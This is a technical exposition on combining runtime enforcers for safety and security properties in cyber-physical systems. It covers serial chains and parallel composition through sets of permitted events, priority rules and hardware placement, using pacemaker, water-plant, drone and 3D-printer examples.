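When synchronous enforcers in a serial chain make conflicting edits, the last edit is final. An engineer can enforce another property by adding an enforcer to the chain, but a later edit can violate a property that an earlier enforcer has already checked.

### The order of steps within a tick

The simplest chain wraps one enforcer around another. The outer enforcer faces the environment and the inner one sits next to the program. In each tick:

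1. The outer enforcer reads the input x and passes on x₁.
2. The inner enforcer reads x₁ and passes x₂ to the program.
3. The program runs once on x₂ and returns y.
4. The inner enforcer reads y and passes on y₁.
5. The outer enforcer reads y₁ and releases y₂.

The resulting event (x₂, y₂) consists of the input the program received and the output the environment received. Neither enforcer has a record of the whole event, because the outer one lacks x₂ and the inner one lacks y₂.

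Suppose a program controls a pump, and a sensor reports whether a valve is open or closed, using one signal for each position. The outer enforcer forbids running the pump while the valve is closed. The inner enforcer requires the sensor to report exactly one position. In one tick, the sensor reports neither. The outer enforcer passes this input on because the "closed" signal is absent. The inner enforcer then makes the cautious correction, sending "closed" to the program. If the program still switches on the pump, the outer enforcer checks this output against the original input, which has no "closed" signal, and releases it. In the resulting event, the pump runs with the valve closed, which violates the outer enforcer's property.

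If an outer enforcer removes an output that an inner enforcer has already counted, the inner enforcer's property can be violated several ticks later. Suppose a pacemaker has an inner enforcer for P5, which requires a ventricular event within LRI = 5 ticks of the last one, and an outer enforcer for P4, which forbids a pulse within URI = 3 ticks. The pacemaker releases a pulse in tick 0. The program issues another in tick 2 and then stops, and the heart produces no beats of its own. The inner enforcer restarts its clock in tick 2, but the outer enforcer removes that pulse because it comes too early. The inner enforcer therefore waits until tick 7 to add a pulse, although P5 required one by tick 5.

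Both errors disappear if every enforcer tests outputs against the final input and updates its state from the final event. *Runtime Interchange of Enforcers for Adaptive Attacks* (Baird, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) does this by running all the input enforcers first in each tick, then the controller, and then all the output enforcers, which receive the edited input. The enforcers update their states last, all from the same event. The paper's enforcers simulate attacks on drones, but the same order works for protective enforcers. With this order, the pump would stay off and the pacemaker would add its pulse in tick 5.

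### How a later edit undoes an earlier one

A chain can still fail when every enforcer has the full event. Consider two properties of a program with an input A and outputs P and Q:

- Exclusive: P and Q never occur together.
- Reply: whenever A is 1, P is 1.

Suppose A is 1 and the program emits (1, 1), meaning both P and Q, which violates Exclusive. The enforcer for Exclusive can correct this by changing one signal, giving either (0, 1) or (1, 0). If it picks (0, 1), the enforcer for Reply has to restore P. It can change one signal to give (1, 1) or two to give (1, 0). An enforcer that makes the smallest change picks (1, 1), which violates Exclusive again.

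Reversing the order doesn't help here. The enforcer for Reply passes (1, 1) because P is present, and the enforcer for Exclusive changes it to (0, 1), which violates Reply. Yet (1, 0) would have satisfied both properties.

The result depends on the order of the enforcers and on which signal the Exclusive enforcer keeps when it has to remove one. The table shows what each chain releases when A is 1.

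| Program emits (P, Q) | Exclusive first, keeping Q | Exclusive first, keeping P | Reply first, Exclusive keeping Q | Reply first, Exclusive keeping P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1), violation | (1, 1), violation | (0, 1), violation | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1), violation | (1, 0) | (0, 1), violation | (1, 0) |

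Only the chain in the last column works for every output. Running a faulty chain repeatedly within the tick does not reliably fix it. If the enforcer for Exclusive keeps Q, the output alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 1) forever.

For some sets of properties, no order of the enforcers works. The pacemaker's P1 forbids pacing the atrium and the ventricle in the same tick, while P3 sometimes requires an atrial pulse and P2 sometimes requires a ventricular one. The enforcer for P1 has to come last, because otherwise another enforcer could add a pulse after P1 has been checked. If the program paces both chambers, the enforcer for P1 must keep the atrial pulse when P3's deadline has arrived and the ventricular pulse when P2's deadline has arrived. This enforcer has only one non-violating state and can receive identical signals in the two situations, so no fixed rule lets it keep the right pulse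 in both.

### An early warning from software security

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *A Calculus for Composing Security Policies*, described the same kind of interference between monitors for untrusted programs. Their policies can accept a program's action, suppress it, perform an action of their own, or halt the program. They warned that running such policies side by side does not necessarily enforce all of them.

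In one example, a file policy closes any files that a program leaves open when it ends. A logging policy should record every action, but if the two policies run in parallel, it does not record these closings because the file policy performs them. In another example, one policy approves every file action and a stricter one suppresses some of them, so it is unclear what should happen to the suppressed actions.

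Their first remedy is a type system, which checks policies for interference before they run. For policy i, let Rᵢ be the set of actions it regulates and Fᵢ the set of actions it may suppress or perform itself. The type system accepts a parallel combination of two policies only if

R₁ ∩ F₂ = ∅ and R₂ ∩ F₁ = ∅.

A memory limit and the file policy pass this test because the first regulates memory allocation and the second regulates opening and closing files. The logging and file policies fail it because the logging policy regulates closing files, which the file policy may do itself.

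For policies that fail the test, Bauer and colleagues let the programmer explicitly put them in sequence, so that the second policy receives the actions that the first has let through or added. If the file policy comes first, the logging policy records the closings. The programmer resolves the conflict by choosing the order, and the type system does not apply the interference test to sequences. An equivalent rule for synchronous enforcers would accept Exclusive and Reply in either order, including the combinations that fail.

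*Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring* (Ligatti, 2006) presents a full implementation of the language, called Polymer, for Java programs. Engineers can use it to define their own ways of combining policies instead of choosing from a fixed list. Policies in Polymer return suggestions, which Ligatti ranks by their impact on the program. This ranking helps when one policy would allow an action and another would halt the program. It helps less with Exclusive, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) each remove one signal, so neither is stricter.

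Another policy language, *PoCo*, addresses the missed closings more directly. It lets policies react to obligations, which are actions that other policies require the monitor to perform, and includes a way to resolve conflicts.

### When a plain chain works

Bauer and colleagues' test also applies to synchronous enforcers if signals replace actions. If no enforcer edits a signal that appears in another enforcer's property, each enforcer's edits can affect only its own property, so the enforcers can be chained in any order.

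Baird and colleagues impose a stricter condition, that enforcers active at the same time must have separate input and output channels. Enforcers that share a channel can still take turns, because a manager activates and suspends them during the run. Suspension is reasonable for simulated attacks, but a protective enforcer gives no protection while it is suspended.

A chain needs only half of the interference test, because only later edits can undo earlier ones. It is enough that no enforcer edits a signal that an earlier enforcer's property mentions. Each property then holds once its enforcer has finished, and later edits cannot affect it. This argument assumes that each enforcer can always satisfy its property using only the signals it may still edit.

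Exclusive and Reply fail the full test but can pass this half of it if the enforcer for Reply comes first and the enforcer for Exclusive edits only Q. Removing Q is always enough to satisfy Exclusive, and it cannot violate Reply, which depends only on A and P. The last column of the table shows this chain.

A chain also works in any order if its enforcers only remove outputs and removing an output never violates any of the properties. P1 and P4 meet these conditions if P4 restricts only pulses.

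Even then, the order can affect how much the chain removes. Suppose the program paces both chambers and the ventricular pulse comes too early. If the enforcer for P1 runs first and removes the atrial pulse, the enforcer for P4 then removes the ventricular pulse, and the patient receives neither. If the enforcer for P4 runs first, it removes the ventricular pulse, and the atrial pulse passes unchanged.

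### Passing permitted events down the chain

For properties such as P1, P2 and P3, the chain must not select an edit until every enforcer has contributed. It can do this by passing along the set of all events that are still permitted, instead of one edited event. Each enforcer removes the events that would violate its property in its current state, and the chain then selects one of the remaining events.

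In the example with A = 1, the set starts with all four outputs. The enforcer for Exclusive deletes (1, 1), and the enforcer for Reply then deletes (0, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves (1, 0). In the reverse order, the enforcer for Reply leaves (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the enforcer for Exclusive then deletes (1, 1). Both orders give the same result because each enforcer only deletes events.

The set has to contain whole events, with their inputs and outputs together. Suppose a property called Steady also requires Q to be 1 in every tick. When A is 1, any two of the three properties have a permitted output in common, but all three together have none:

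| Property | Permitted outputs (P, Q) when A = 1 |
|---|---|
| Exclusive | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Reply | (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| Steady | (0, 1), (1, 1) |

If the enforcers passed along only the permitted inputs, each would accept A = 1 and the conflict would appear after the program had run, when it is too late to change the input. Passing whole events lets the chain find the conflict before it calls the program. Only one of the eight possible events remains, with A = 0 and output (0, 1), so the chain changes A to 0.

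A tick then takes these steps:

1. Start with the set of all events, and let each enforcer delete those that its property forbids.
2. If the set contains an event with the received input, pass that input to the program. Otherwise, choose an input from one of the remaining events.
3. Run the program once.
4. If the set contains the program's output together with the chosen input, release that output. Otherwise, choose an output that the set contains with the same input.
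5. Update every enforcer from the released event.

The loop of Pinisetty and colleagues would run the same tests on the product automaton, so their proof applies if the properties are compatible. The designer still has to check compatibility beforehand, because the set describes only the current tick.

The chain needs a different starting set when inputs are measured, as the pacemaker shows. Its two inputs and two outputs give 16 possible events. Suppose P2's deadline has arrived without a natural ventricular beat, but P4 still forbids a ventricular pulse. The enforcer for P1 deletes the 4 events that pace both chambers, which leaves 12. The enforcer for P2 deletes the 4 with no ventricular beat or pulse, which leaves 8. The enforcer for P4 then deletes the 4 with a ventricular pulse. The remaining 4 all contain a natural ventricular beat, so the chain would report to the program a beat that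 never happened.

To prevent this, the chain can start with only the events that contain the actual input. In this example, the enforcers then delete all of them. An empty set means that the properties conflict, and the designer can decide in advance how the device should respond, such as by following a priority rule and raising an alarm.

For on/off signals, the chain can store the set with one bit per event, so the pacemaker needs 16 bits. Ten inputs and ten outputs would need about a million bits, or 128 kilobytes. If the inputs are measurements that the chain is not allowed to change, only the outputs vary, and ten outputs need 1,024 bits. Numeric signals need a more compact description, such as a range of permitted values.

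This method also requires each enforcer to report every event that its property permits, whereas a plain chain needs only the edited event. An engineer would have to modify any enforcer that outputs only its own edited event before using it this way.

### The cost of a growing chain

Measurements from a drone swarm support keeping enforcers separate. In *Incremental Security Enforcement for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compile time, compiled code size and execution time all grew linearly with the number of policies, whereas a monolithic enforcer suffered from state-space explosion.

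Overhead should grow linearly with the number of policies in any scheme that keeps the enforcers separate, because each new policy adds its own code and its own work in every tick. This would be true even of a plain chain that fails on Exclusive and Reply, so correctness needs an argument separate from these measurements of overhead.

As an alternative to chaining, *easy-rte* can build a product automatically. PRETgroup labels this feature "experimental" and gives an example that combines two pacemaker policies.

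Even linear growth matters when ticks are short. At the time per enforcer that Wu and colleagues measured, 100 enforcers in series would add 10 to 60 microseconds to each tick. That is negligible in a 10-millisecond tick but could exceed a 50-microsecond one. In hardware, a chain can also limit the clock speed. In their study of a 3D printer, Baird and colleagues reached higher clock frequencies with parallel enforcers than with existing serial approaches.

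In a plain chain, an enforcer added at the end makes the final edit, so a patch against a new attack can undo an older protection. If the engineer adds the patch at the front instead, the older enforcers can undo it. Before adding an enforcer at the end, the engineer should check that it doesn't edit any signal that an existing property mentions. A chain that passes sets of events avoids this problem and leaves the existing enforcers unchanged, but the engineer has to check again that all the properties are compatible.

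## Running synchronous enforcers in parallel

When a chain of enforcers passes along sets of permitted events, their order does not affect the final set. The enforcers can therefore compute their sets at the same time, and an extra component, the selector, can pick an event that is in every set. Splitting each tick into an input round and an output round keeps the sets small, but it can also let through an input for which the enforcers have no common output.

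### Two rounds in every tick

Let qᵢ be the current state of enforcer i, Xᵢ its allowed set of inputs, and Yᵢ(x′) its allowed set of outputs given the input x′. A tick then takes these steps:

1. Read the input x from the environment.
2. Every enforcer computes Xᵢ from its own state, and the selector intersects these sets.
3. If x is in the intersection, let x′ = x. Otherwise, the selector picks x′ from the intersection.
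4. Run the program once on x′ and read its output y.
5. Every enforcer computes Yᵢ(x′), and the selector intersects these sets.
6. If y is in the intersection, let y′ = y. Otherwise, the selector picks y′ from the intersection.
7. Release (x′, y′), and let every enforcer update its state from this event.

With one enforcer, this is the loop that Pinisetty and colleagues use to enforce a single property. When there are several enforcers, they only compute what their own properties permit, and the selector makes all the edits.

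This scheme handles the pacemaker properties P1, P2 and P3, for which no chain of fixed edits works. Suppose the program paces both chambers in a tick without natural beats. The table lists the permitted outputs as pairs (AP, VP).

| | P3's deadline has arrived | P2's deadline has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| P1 permits | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| P2 permits | all four | (0, 1), (1, 1) |
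| P3 permits | (1, 0), (1, 1) | all four |
| Common output | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The enforcer for P1 computes the same set both times. The other two sets determine which pulse the selector keeps.

As long as no intersection is empty, the scheme is sound by induction. Suppose no automaton is in its violation state before a tick. The selector chooses a y′ that belongs to every Yᵢ(x′), so the event (x′, y′) moves no automaton into its violation state. All the automata advance on that event, so none is in its violation state before the next tick.

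The scheme is also transparent. If appending (x, y) to the events released so far would satisfy every property, then x is in every Xᵢ, because y makes it acceptable, and the selector passes x unchanged. The output y is in every Yᵢ(x), so it also passes unchanged. Monotonicity and instantaneity hold because each tick adds exactly one event to the output, and causality holds because the selector fixes the input before the program runs.

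### Why the enforcers must supply sets

Letting each existing enforcer edit the event and then merging the edits would be simpler, but it can fail even when the enforcers edit different signals. Suppose one property requires outputs P and Q to be equal, another requires Q and R to be equal, and the program emits (1, 0, 1) for (P, Q, R). The first enforcer may correct this by changing P to 0, and the second by changing Q to 1. Each edit is valid by itself, but together they give (0, 1, 1), which violates the first property.

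The sets of allowed outputs contain the information that the edits lack. The first property allows every output with P = Q and the second allows every output with Q = R, so the only outputs that both allow are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). A selector that makes the smallest change releases (1, 1, 1).

The selector also needs only one tie-breaking rule. If that rule is deterministic, the combined enforcer is too, and engineers can add or reorder enforcers without changing how the selector chooses among the remaining outputs.

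### When every enforcer allows an input but no output remains

Consider a program with one input and one output, and two properties:

- Property 1: whenever the input is 1, the output is 1.
- Property 2: whenever the input is 1, the output is 0.

Both properties allow input 1, since each accepts it with some output. The intersection of the input sets is therefore {0, 1}, and the selector passes 1 to the program. In the output round, property 1 permits only output 1 and property 2 permits only output 0. Their intersection is empty, and it is too late to change the input because the program has already run.

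A monolithic enforcer would have changed the input to 0. Its automaton accepts only the events (0, 0) and (0, 1), so after projection on inputs, 0 is the only allowed value.

In general, the monolithic enforcer allows an input x if

there is an output y such that every property accepts (x, y),

whereas the intersection of the separate input sets contains x if

for every property, there is an output y such that the property accepts (x, y).

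The first condition implies the second, because one common output satisfies every property. The converse fails when different properties need different outputs. Projecting the conjunction onto the inputs can therefore give a smaller set than intersecting the separate projections, but never a larger one.

This failure is specific to bidirectional enforcement. If enforcers could edit only outputs, the conflict on input 1 would be unavoidable even for a monolithic enforcer. Here the conjunction is enforceable, but the parallel scheme still fails. The usual compatibility check does not detect the problem, because input 0 is always acceptable and the product automaton therefore has no dead end. The failure can occur in the first tick, so it does not depend on dead ends that appear only after several ticks.

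As before, changing an input is more suitable when the input is a request than when it is a measurement. For example, one rule may require the controller to obey every request to open a valve, while a security rule forbids it from opening the valve on request. Canceling the request satisfies both rules and keeps the valve closed.

### Checking for a common output before the program runs

The selector can avoid the failure by testing each input before passing it to the program. After the input round, every enforcer computes Yᵢ(x) for the received input x. If these sets share an output, the selector passes x to the program. Otherwise, it treats x as forbidden and tests other inputs from the intersection until it finds one with a common output. In the example, input 1 fails this test and input 0 passes.

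The extra test preserves transparency. If (x, y) satisfies every property, y is a common output, so x still passes. If the selector tests the inputs in order of how many signals they change, it also finds the smallest possible change.

The selector needs little memory because it tests one input combination at a time. With ten binary inputs and ten binary outputs, it holds 1,024 bits, one for each output combination. In the worst case it has to test all 1,024 input combinations, or about a million pairs of input and output combinations. The tick has to be long enough for this, unless the system can compute some of the results beforehand.

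The test is unnecessary when no output signal appears in more than one property. For each input, the selector can then build a common output without conflict by taking each property's output signals from an output which that property permits.

Suppose each property restricts a single numeric output, such as a motor's speed, to a range that includes its endpoints. If every two ranges overlap, all of them have at least one speed in common. The ranges that set the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit overlap, so the first limit is no greater than the second, and any speed from the first to the second satisfies every property.

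For ten such properties with three non-violating states each, a designer can check 45 pairs with at most 9 combined states each, or 405 in total, instead of a full product with up to 59,049. For every allowed input and every reachable combination of states, each pair must permit a common speed. If the enforcer may edit inputs, the input sets must also have a common value; otherwise, every property must accept every input. Checking pairs is not generally enough for on/off signals, as the example of Exclusive, Reply and Steady showed.

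### Parallel enforcers in hardware

Baird and colleagues developed a framework that composes many security policies in parallel and compiles them into hardware. They did so because complex systems lacked an automatic way to compose policies, and because an attacker might exploit the enforcer, which is itself a digital component. Enforcement in hardware does not rely on firmware or software that could be vulnerable.

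The framework was tested with policies against a set of attacks on a fused filament fabrication printer, a 3D printer that builds objects from layers of melted plastic. The design's use of logic elements and registers grew linearly with the number of policies. Logic elements are the small configurable circuits that compute on a programmable chip, and registers store values between clock cycles. In the conventional monolithic approach, the number of states grows exponentially. The drone-swarm study, *Incremental Security Enforcement for Cyber-Physical Systems*, found linear growth in running time and code size, and this result extends that finding to chip area.

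One would expect linear growth from a parallel design, because each policy adds its own state and logic, and intersecting one more set takes one more AND gate for each possible value. But this holds only while the signals stay the same. If the circuit has one wire per possible output, every new on/off output signal doubles the number of wires, so a printer with many outputs would need a more compact way to represent the sets.

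Register counts alone are a misleading measure of how much hardware parallel enforcers save over a monolithic one. Ten separate three-state automata need 2 bits each, or 20 in total. Their product has up to 59,049 non-violating states, but 16 bits can encode all of these and the violation state, so a monolithic enforcer could use fewer registers for its states. The exponential growth is in the logic that computes the next state and the permitted events, so the number of logic elements is the more informative measure.

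Baird and colleagues probably reached higher clock frequencies than existing serial designs because the longest path through their circuit is shorter. A clock cycle must last long enough for a signal to travel along that path, which goes through every enforcer in a serial design but only through the slowest enforcer and then the selector in a parallel one. Intersecting ten sets takes only four layers of two-input gates.

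Roop's hardware delays for the pacemaker (8 nanoseconds for P1 and 90 to 120 for each of the other four) indicate how much time running the enforcers in parallel could save. If the delays in a chain add up, the five enforcers take between 368 and 488 nanoseconds. In parallel they would take at most 120, plus the time to intersect the sets and select an output. In software on a single processor core, the enforcers would still run one after another, so a parallel scheme would remove the dependence on order but would not save this time.

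*Novel Formal Methods for the Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a University of Auckland thesis, presents both parallel enforcers for a 3D printer and enforcers that attack drones. It argues that earlier work on enforcement had not considered the attacker's perspective, and that this omission can undermine a defense. With parallel enforcers, an attacker may be able to make the intersection empty on purpose, so it matters what the selector does in that case.

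### Sets of permitted commands for a drone

De Niz and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute approach composition from control engineering. In *Certifiable Distributed Runtime Assurance* (2017), de Niz defines an enforcer by its period P, a set C of enforceable states, a function μ and a utility U. For each state s in C, μ(s) is a set of commands that lead to another state in C. The enforcer passes a command in μ(s) unchanged and replaces any other command with one from μ(s). To combine two enforcers, de Niz intersects μ₁(s) and μ₂(s).

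These enforcers edit only commands, and the measured state s is fixed before they compute their sets, so the problem with projected inputs cannot occur. However, the intersection of their sets can still be empty.

The intersection matters even for a single fence, as the virtual fence of de Niz and colleagues shows. Their drone flies at constant speed, so each command is just a heading between 0 and 360 degrees. When the drone comes within a margin of δ_B + δ_P of one side of the rectangular fence, the enforcer picks a heading from a 150-degree range that points away from that side. Here δ_P is the distance the drone can cover in one period, and δ_B is how far it can still travel against the correction.

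In a corner, the drone is close to two sides. The range of headings for one side runs from 285 through 0 to 75 degrees, and the range for the adjacent side runs from 195 to 345. De Niz and colleagues' rule chooses a heading for the closest side only, so it could pick 60 degrees, which is in the first range but takes the drone toward the adjacent side. If a designer treats each side as a separate property and intersects the ranges, only the headings from 285 to 345 degrees remain, which all lead away from both sides.

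The ranges for opposite sides of the fence have no heading in common, so the intersection is empty if the fence is so narrow that the drone is within the margin of both. Even heading ranges that overlap in pairs may have no heading common to all of them, unlike ranges of motor speeds, because headings wrap around. For example, three ranges of 150 degrees centered on 0, 120 and 240 degrees overlap in pairs, but no heading is in all three.

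A list with one bit per command is impractical for headings, so de Niz and colleagues wrote their enforcers as logical formulas and ran them with the solver Z3. They did this partly to make the enforcers easier to compose. Joining two formulas with "and" intersects their sets, and the solver looks for a command that satisfies both.

The system reserves part of each period for a hover command, which replaces the solver's answer if that answer is late. If a task may use C milliseconds for normal computation and this fallback needs E milliseconds, the task's budget is C + E, and the fallback starts once the first C milliseconds run out. With several enforcers, the fallback is safe only if hovering belongs to every μᵢ(s) at that moment.

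### What survives when a property gives way

De Niz resolves an empty intersection by ranking the enforcers. The combined set is

μ₁₂(s) = μ₁(s) ∩ μ₂(s) if this set is not empty, and μ₁(s) otherwise.

The higher-priority property keeps its full guarantee. In every case, the command comes from μ₁(s) and leads to another state in C₁, where the first enforcer again has a permitted command. The second enforcer cannot change this because it can only remove commands from μ₁(s).

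The lower-priority property is guaranteed only until the first conflict. The command chosen in that tick may take the system out of C₂. Outside C₂, the second enforcer has no command that is certain to prevent a violation. The violation may come later. For example, a drone may still be inside its fence but too close to it to stop in time. The second enforcer can resume if the system returns to C₂, but the rule does not ensure that it does.

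An attacker may exploit the ranking by deliberately creating a conflict between properties. For example, if keeping drones apart ranks above keeping each drone inside its fence, an attacker could fly a second drone at one near its fence and force it across. The ranking should therefore reflect which violation does the least harm, even if the conflict seems unlikely in normal use.

For a safety automaton, a priority rule also has to specify what happens after the violation. In the earlier pacemaker conflict, an atrial beat in tick 20 makes P2 require a pulse by tick 35, while P4, with URI = 50, forbids one before tick 50. If P2 ranks above P4, the selector releases the pulse in tick 35. P4's automaton then enters its violation state, which it can never leave. Its allowed set stays empty, so the enforcer stops protecting the patient from pulses that come too soon.

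The designer can prevent this by giving P4 a recovery rule. If P4 is overridden, its automaton treats the released pulse as an ordinary ventricular event, resets its clock, and forbids further pulses until tick 85. The run as a whole still violates P4, but P4 is overridden only in ticks where a higher-ranking property leaves no alternative.

If P4 ranks above P2, the recovery rule has to be different. P2 is an obligation, so its automaton should keep requiring the pulse after the deadline. The selector then releases the pulse in tick 50, when P4 first permits it, 30 ticks after the atrial beat instead of 15. If the automaton dropped the obligation, the patient might have to wait until P5 required a pulse.

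### Ranking more than two properties

Intersection gives the same result however an engineer groups the sets, but the priority rule does not. Suppose there are three properties in descending order of priority, with these permitted commands:

- μ₁ = {a, b}
- μ₂ = {b, c}
- μ₃ = {c}

Combining the first two sets gives {b}. Adding the third gives an empty intersection, so the result stays {b}, and the command b satisfies the first two properties. Combining the last two sets first gives {c}. This has nothing in common with μ₁, so the rule falls back to {a, b}, and the selector may choose a, which satisfies only the first property.

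The selector should therefore start with the highest-priority set and work down the ranking, skipping any set that would leave no command. A property is then dropped only if no command satisfies it together with the higher-ranking properties already kept. This also prevents an all-or-nothing fallback, in which one conflict near the bottom of the ranking could disable every property except the first.

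Utilities help the selector choose among the remaining commands. The utility rule de Niz proposes keeps the commands with the highest total utility across the enforcers. If the intersection is empty, the choice is limited to commands in μ₁(s).

Suppose the fence property ranks first, the drone is at the fence's edge, and another drone is approaching. The fence enforcer permits hovering or flying along the fence, but neither keeps the drones far enough apart. A priority rule without utilities would let the drone hover. If the separation enforcer's utility is the resulting distance between the drones, and the fence enforcer gives both actions equal utility, the combination flies the drone along the fence and away from the other one. The separation property still fails, but the drones are farther apart than if the first had hovered.

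As written, the utility rule is not transparent. The combined set contains only the commands with the highest total, so the enforcer replaces even commands that are safe for both properties if their total is lower. To preserve transparency, a designer can test the program's command against the full intersection and use utilities only to choose a replacement. When the intersection is empty, the selector can apply utilities to every command in μ₁(s), since transparency concerns only commands that satisfy all the properties.

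## Placing enforcers in software, controllers and hardware

An enforcer's guarantee holds in the physical world only if the enforcer receives the real signals, nobody has altered it, and nothing changes its outputs before they reach the valves, motors or electrodes. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) points out that engineers often treat enforcers as part of the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for any guarantee to hold. How reasonable this trust is depends largely on where the enforcer runs.

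### In the same program as the controller

Pinisetty and colleagues compile the enforcer and the controller into one program. This needs no extra hardware and adds 12% to 39% to the running time, or at most about a microsecond per tick. It defends well against programming mistakes. But the enforcer and the controller share a processor and memory, so an attacker who can replace the controller's code can probably replace the enforcer's too.

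A crash can also stop both the program and its software enforcer. If the program never returns, the enforcement loop never reaches the step that corrects the output, so a software enforcer for P5 could not add the missing pulse.

### Secure function blocks

Industrial plants use programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that read sensors and send commands to pumps and valves. IEC 61499 is a standard for building distributed control systems from function blocks, which are components with fixed inputs and outputs. Wu and colleagues package an enforcer as a "secure function block", which the engineer connects between the plant and a controller. This requires no changes to the standard.

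Each secure function block contains one block that edits inputs and another that edits outputs. The two blocks exchange the automaton's state and clock values, and the output block also receives the edited inputs, so together they can enforce properties that relate an input to an output.

Wu and colleagues tested five policies on their simulated water-treatment plant. Without enforcers, a tick took 46.9 microseconds on average.

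| Policy | What the enforcer edits | Overhead | Added time per tick (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When tank 1 is full, both of its inlet pumps stay off | Pump commands | 0.45% | 0.21 |
| When tank 2 is full, its controller requests no water | Request | 0.37% | 0.17 |
| When tank 3 is empty, its pump stays off | Pump command | 0.29% | 0.14 |
| Tank 2 counts as full if its reading is out of range, and requests no water when full | Level reading and request | 1.37% | 0.64 |
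| Once started, tank 3's pump runs for at least 5 ticks unless the tank is empty | Pump command | 0.27% | 0.13 |

Wu and colleagues measured these averages on a PC, not on an industrial controller. If the secure function block runs on the same device as the controller, it also has the weaknesses of a software enforcer.

Engineers should check the generated code as well as the policy. For the policy AB5, Wu and colleagues' algorithm adds a missing B when the clock reaches 4, but the code in their appendix adds it at 5, which is a violation under the automaton. The code therefore does not match the automaton, though the delay is harmless if the designer meant "within 5 ticks" literally. A model checker could find this error only with a separate copy of the automaton, because the generated code resets its state as if B had arrived in time.

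### Hardware outside the controller

Pearce and colleagues' smart input/output modules (2019) are enforcers in separate hardware. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu's *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* describes them as sitting between the controllers and the physical process, where they can edit both sensor readings and commands. The modules run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure. Malware in the controller can send a module bad commands, but it cannot rewrite the module if the controller has no way to reprogram the chip.

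Roop prefers to put the pacemaker's enforcer in hardware because an enforcer can edit every signal, so a faulty or compromised one could be catastrophic. Manufacturers can make a circuit permanent, and a circuit is also easier to analyze, since verifying a software enforcer may require modeling the processor and analyzing the whole application, including whether it could halt.

Roop compiled the pacemaker enforcers for a small programmable chip, with these results:

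| Enforcer | Logic elements | Minimum delay (ns) | Dynamic power at 100 kHz (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8 | 8.2 | 0.03 |
| P2 | 158 | 99 | 0.05 |
| P3 | 158 | 97 | 0.05 |
| P4 | 158 | 90 | 0.05 |
| P5 | 158 | 120 | 0.05 |
| Compact joint policy for all five | 343 | 206 | 0.07 |
| Product of P1 to P4 | 494 | 204 | 0.08 |
| Product of all five | 761 | not reported | not reported |

Clocks probably account for most of the circuitry, since P1 has no clock and needs only 8 elements. The five separate enforcers need 640 elements in total, not counting any needed to combine them. That is 16% fewer than the full product needs, but almost twice as many as the compact policy, which shares clocks between properties.

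The minimum delays in the table assume the fastest clock each circuit can use, whereas the power estimates assume a 100 kHz clock. Signals pass through two registers, so at 100 kHz the delay is two clock cycles, or 20 microseconds, which is still negligible in a 10-millisecond tick. Power may matter more, because 0.07 milliwatts over ten years comes to about 6 watt-hours, a heavy demand on an implanted battery.

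Roop argues that the whole system's failure rate equals the enforcer's, because the enforcer takes over when the pacemaker fails. This holds only for failures that P1 to P5 cover. The enforcer also becomes a single point of failure, since a broken one can block the pulses of a healthy pacemaker. Adding an enforcer improves reliability only if it prevents more failures than it causes.

### A timing budget for one tick

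Every check and edit for every property has to fit into the shortest tick, along with the program's own worst-case running time. If n separate enforcers share one processor with the program, the condition is

C_io + C_prog + Σᵢ (Inᵢ + Outᵢ + Updᵢ) ≤ T_min.

Here C_io is the time to read inputs and write outputs, C_prog is the program's running time, and T_min is the shortest tick. For enforcer i, Inᵢ and Outᵢ are the times to check and edit inputs and outputs, and Updᵢ is the time to update its state. All times except T_min are worst cases.

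In this invented example, a controller has ten enforcers and a nominal tick of 1,000 microseconds, but timing variations can shorten a tick to 950 microseconds.

| Task | Worst case (µs) |
|---|---|
| Reading inputs and writing outputs | 60 |
| Running the program | 700 |
| Checking and editing inputs (10 × 8) | 80 |
| Checking and editing outputs (10 × 10) | 100 |
| Updating states (10 × 2) | 20 |
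| Total | 960 |

The design misses its deadline by 10 microseconds. Average times would not reveal the problem, because if the program usually takes 400 microseconds and each enforcer 6, a typical tick takes only 520. An attack can also make many enforcers edit signals in the same tick, so measurements from normal operation may not include the slowest case. Updating the states after releasing the outputs would make the outputs available sooner, but the updates would still have to finish before the next tick.

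Moving all ten enforcers into parallel hardware could solve the problem. If the hardware adds 20 microseconds on the input side and 20 on the output side, including the time to select an edit, the total falls to 60 + 700 + 40 = 800 microseconds, which leaves a margin of 150.

The budget also needs a rule for a program that exceeds its limit. A designer can give a hardware enforcer with its own clock a fixed cutoff, at which it stops waiting and releases a safe output. Lanotte and colleagues assume that malware never makes a controller exceed its maximum cycle time, because that would shut the controller down and reveal the attack. This assumption is plausible only if the attacker wants to remain hidden rather than cause a shutdown.

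### Actions that never reach the enforcer

An enforcer can respond correctly to every event it receives and still fail because an action never produced an event. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Australian telecommunications company Optus, from which an attacker stole the personal data of roughly a third of Australia's population in 2022. Optus had an access-control mechanism, but because of a coding error, an old programming interface did not invoke it.

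The usual model of enforcement has only a system and a decision component, and it assumes that every event reaches the decision component and that the system carries out every edit. Hublet and colleagues add a component that connects the two. In their extended model:

1. The system attempts a concrete action, such as a database read.
2. The connecting component intercepts the action and translates it into abstract events.
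3. The decision component checks the events against the property and edits them if necessary.
4. The connecting component translates the edited events back into actions, and the system executes them.

For Optus, the property might have been that only authenticated users may access the interface. Access through the old or the new interface should have produced the same event, but the old one produced none, so even a flawless decision component might not have prevented the theft.

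Hublet and colleagues define correctness for the connection separately. The specification includes a translation from actions to events, and the connection is sound if translating the executed actions always gives a prefix of the events that the decision component released. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the connection to work with every property and every sound decision component.

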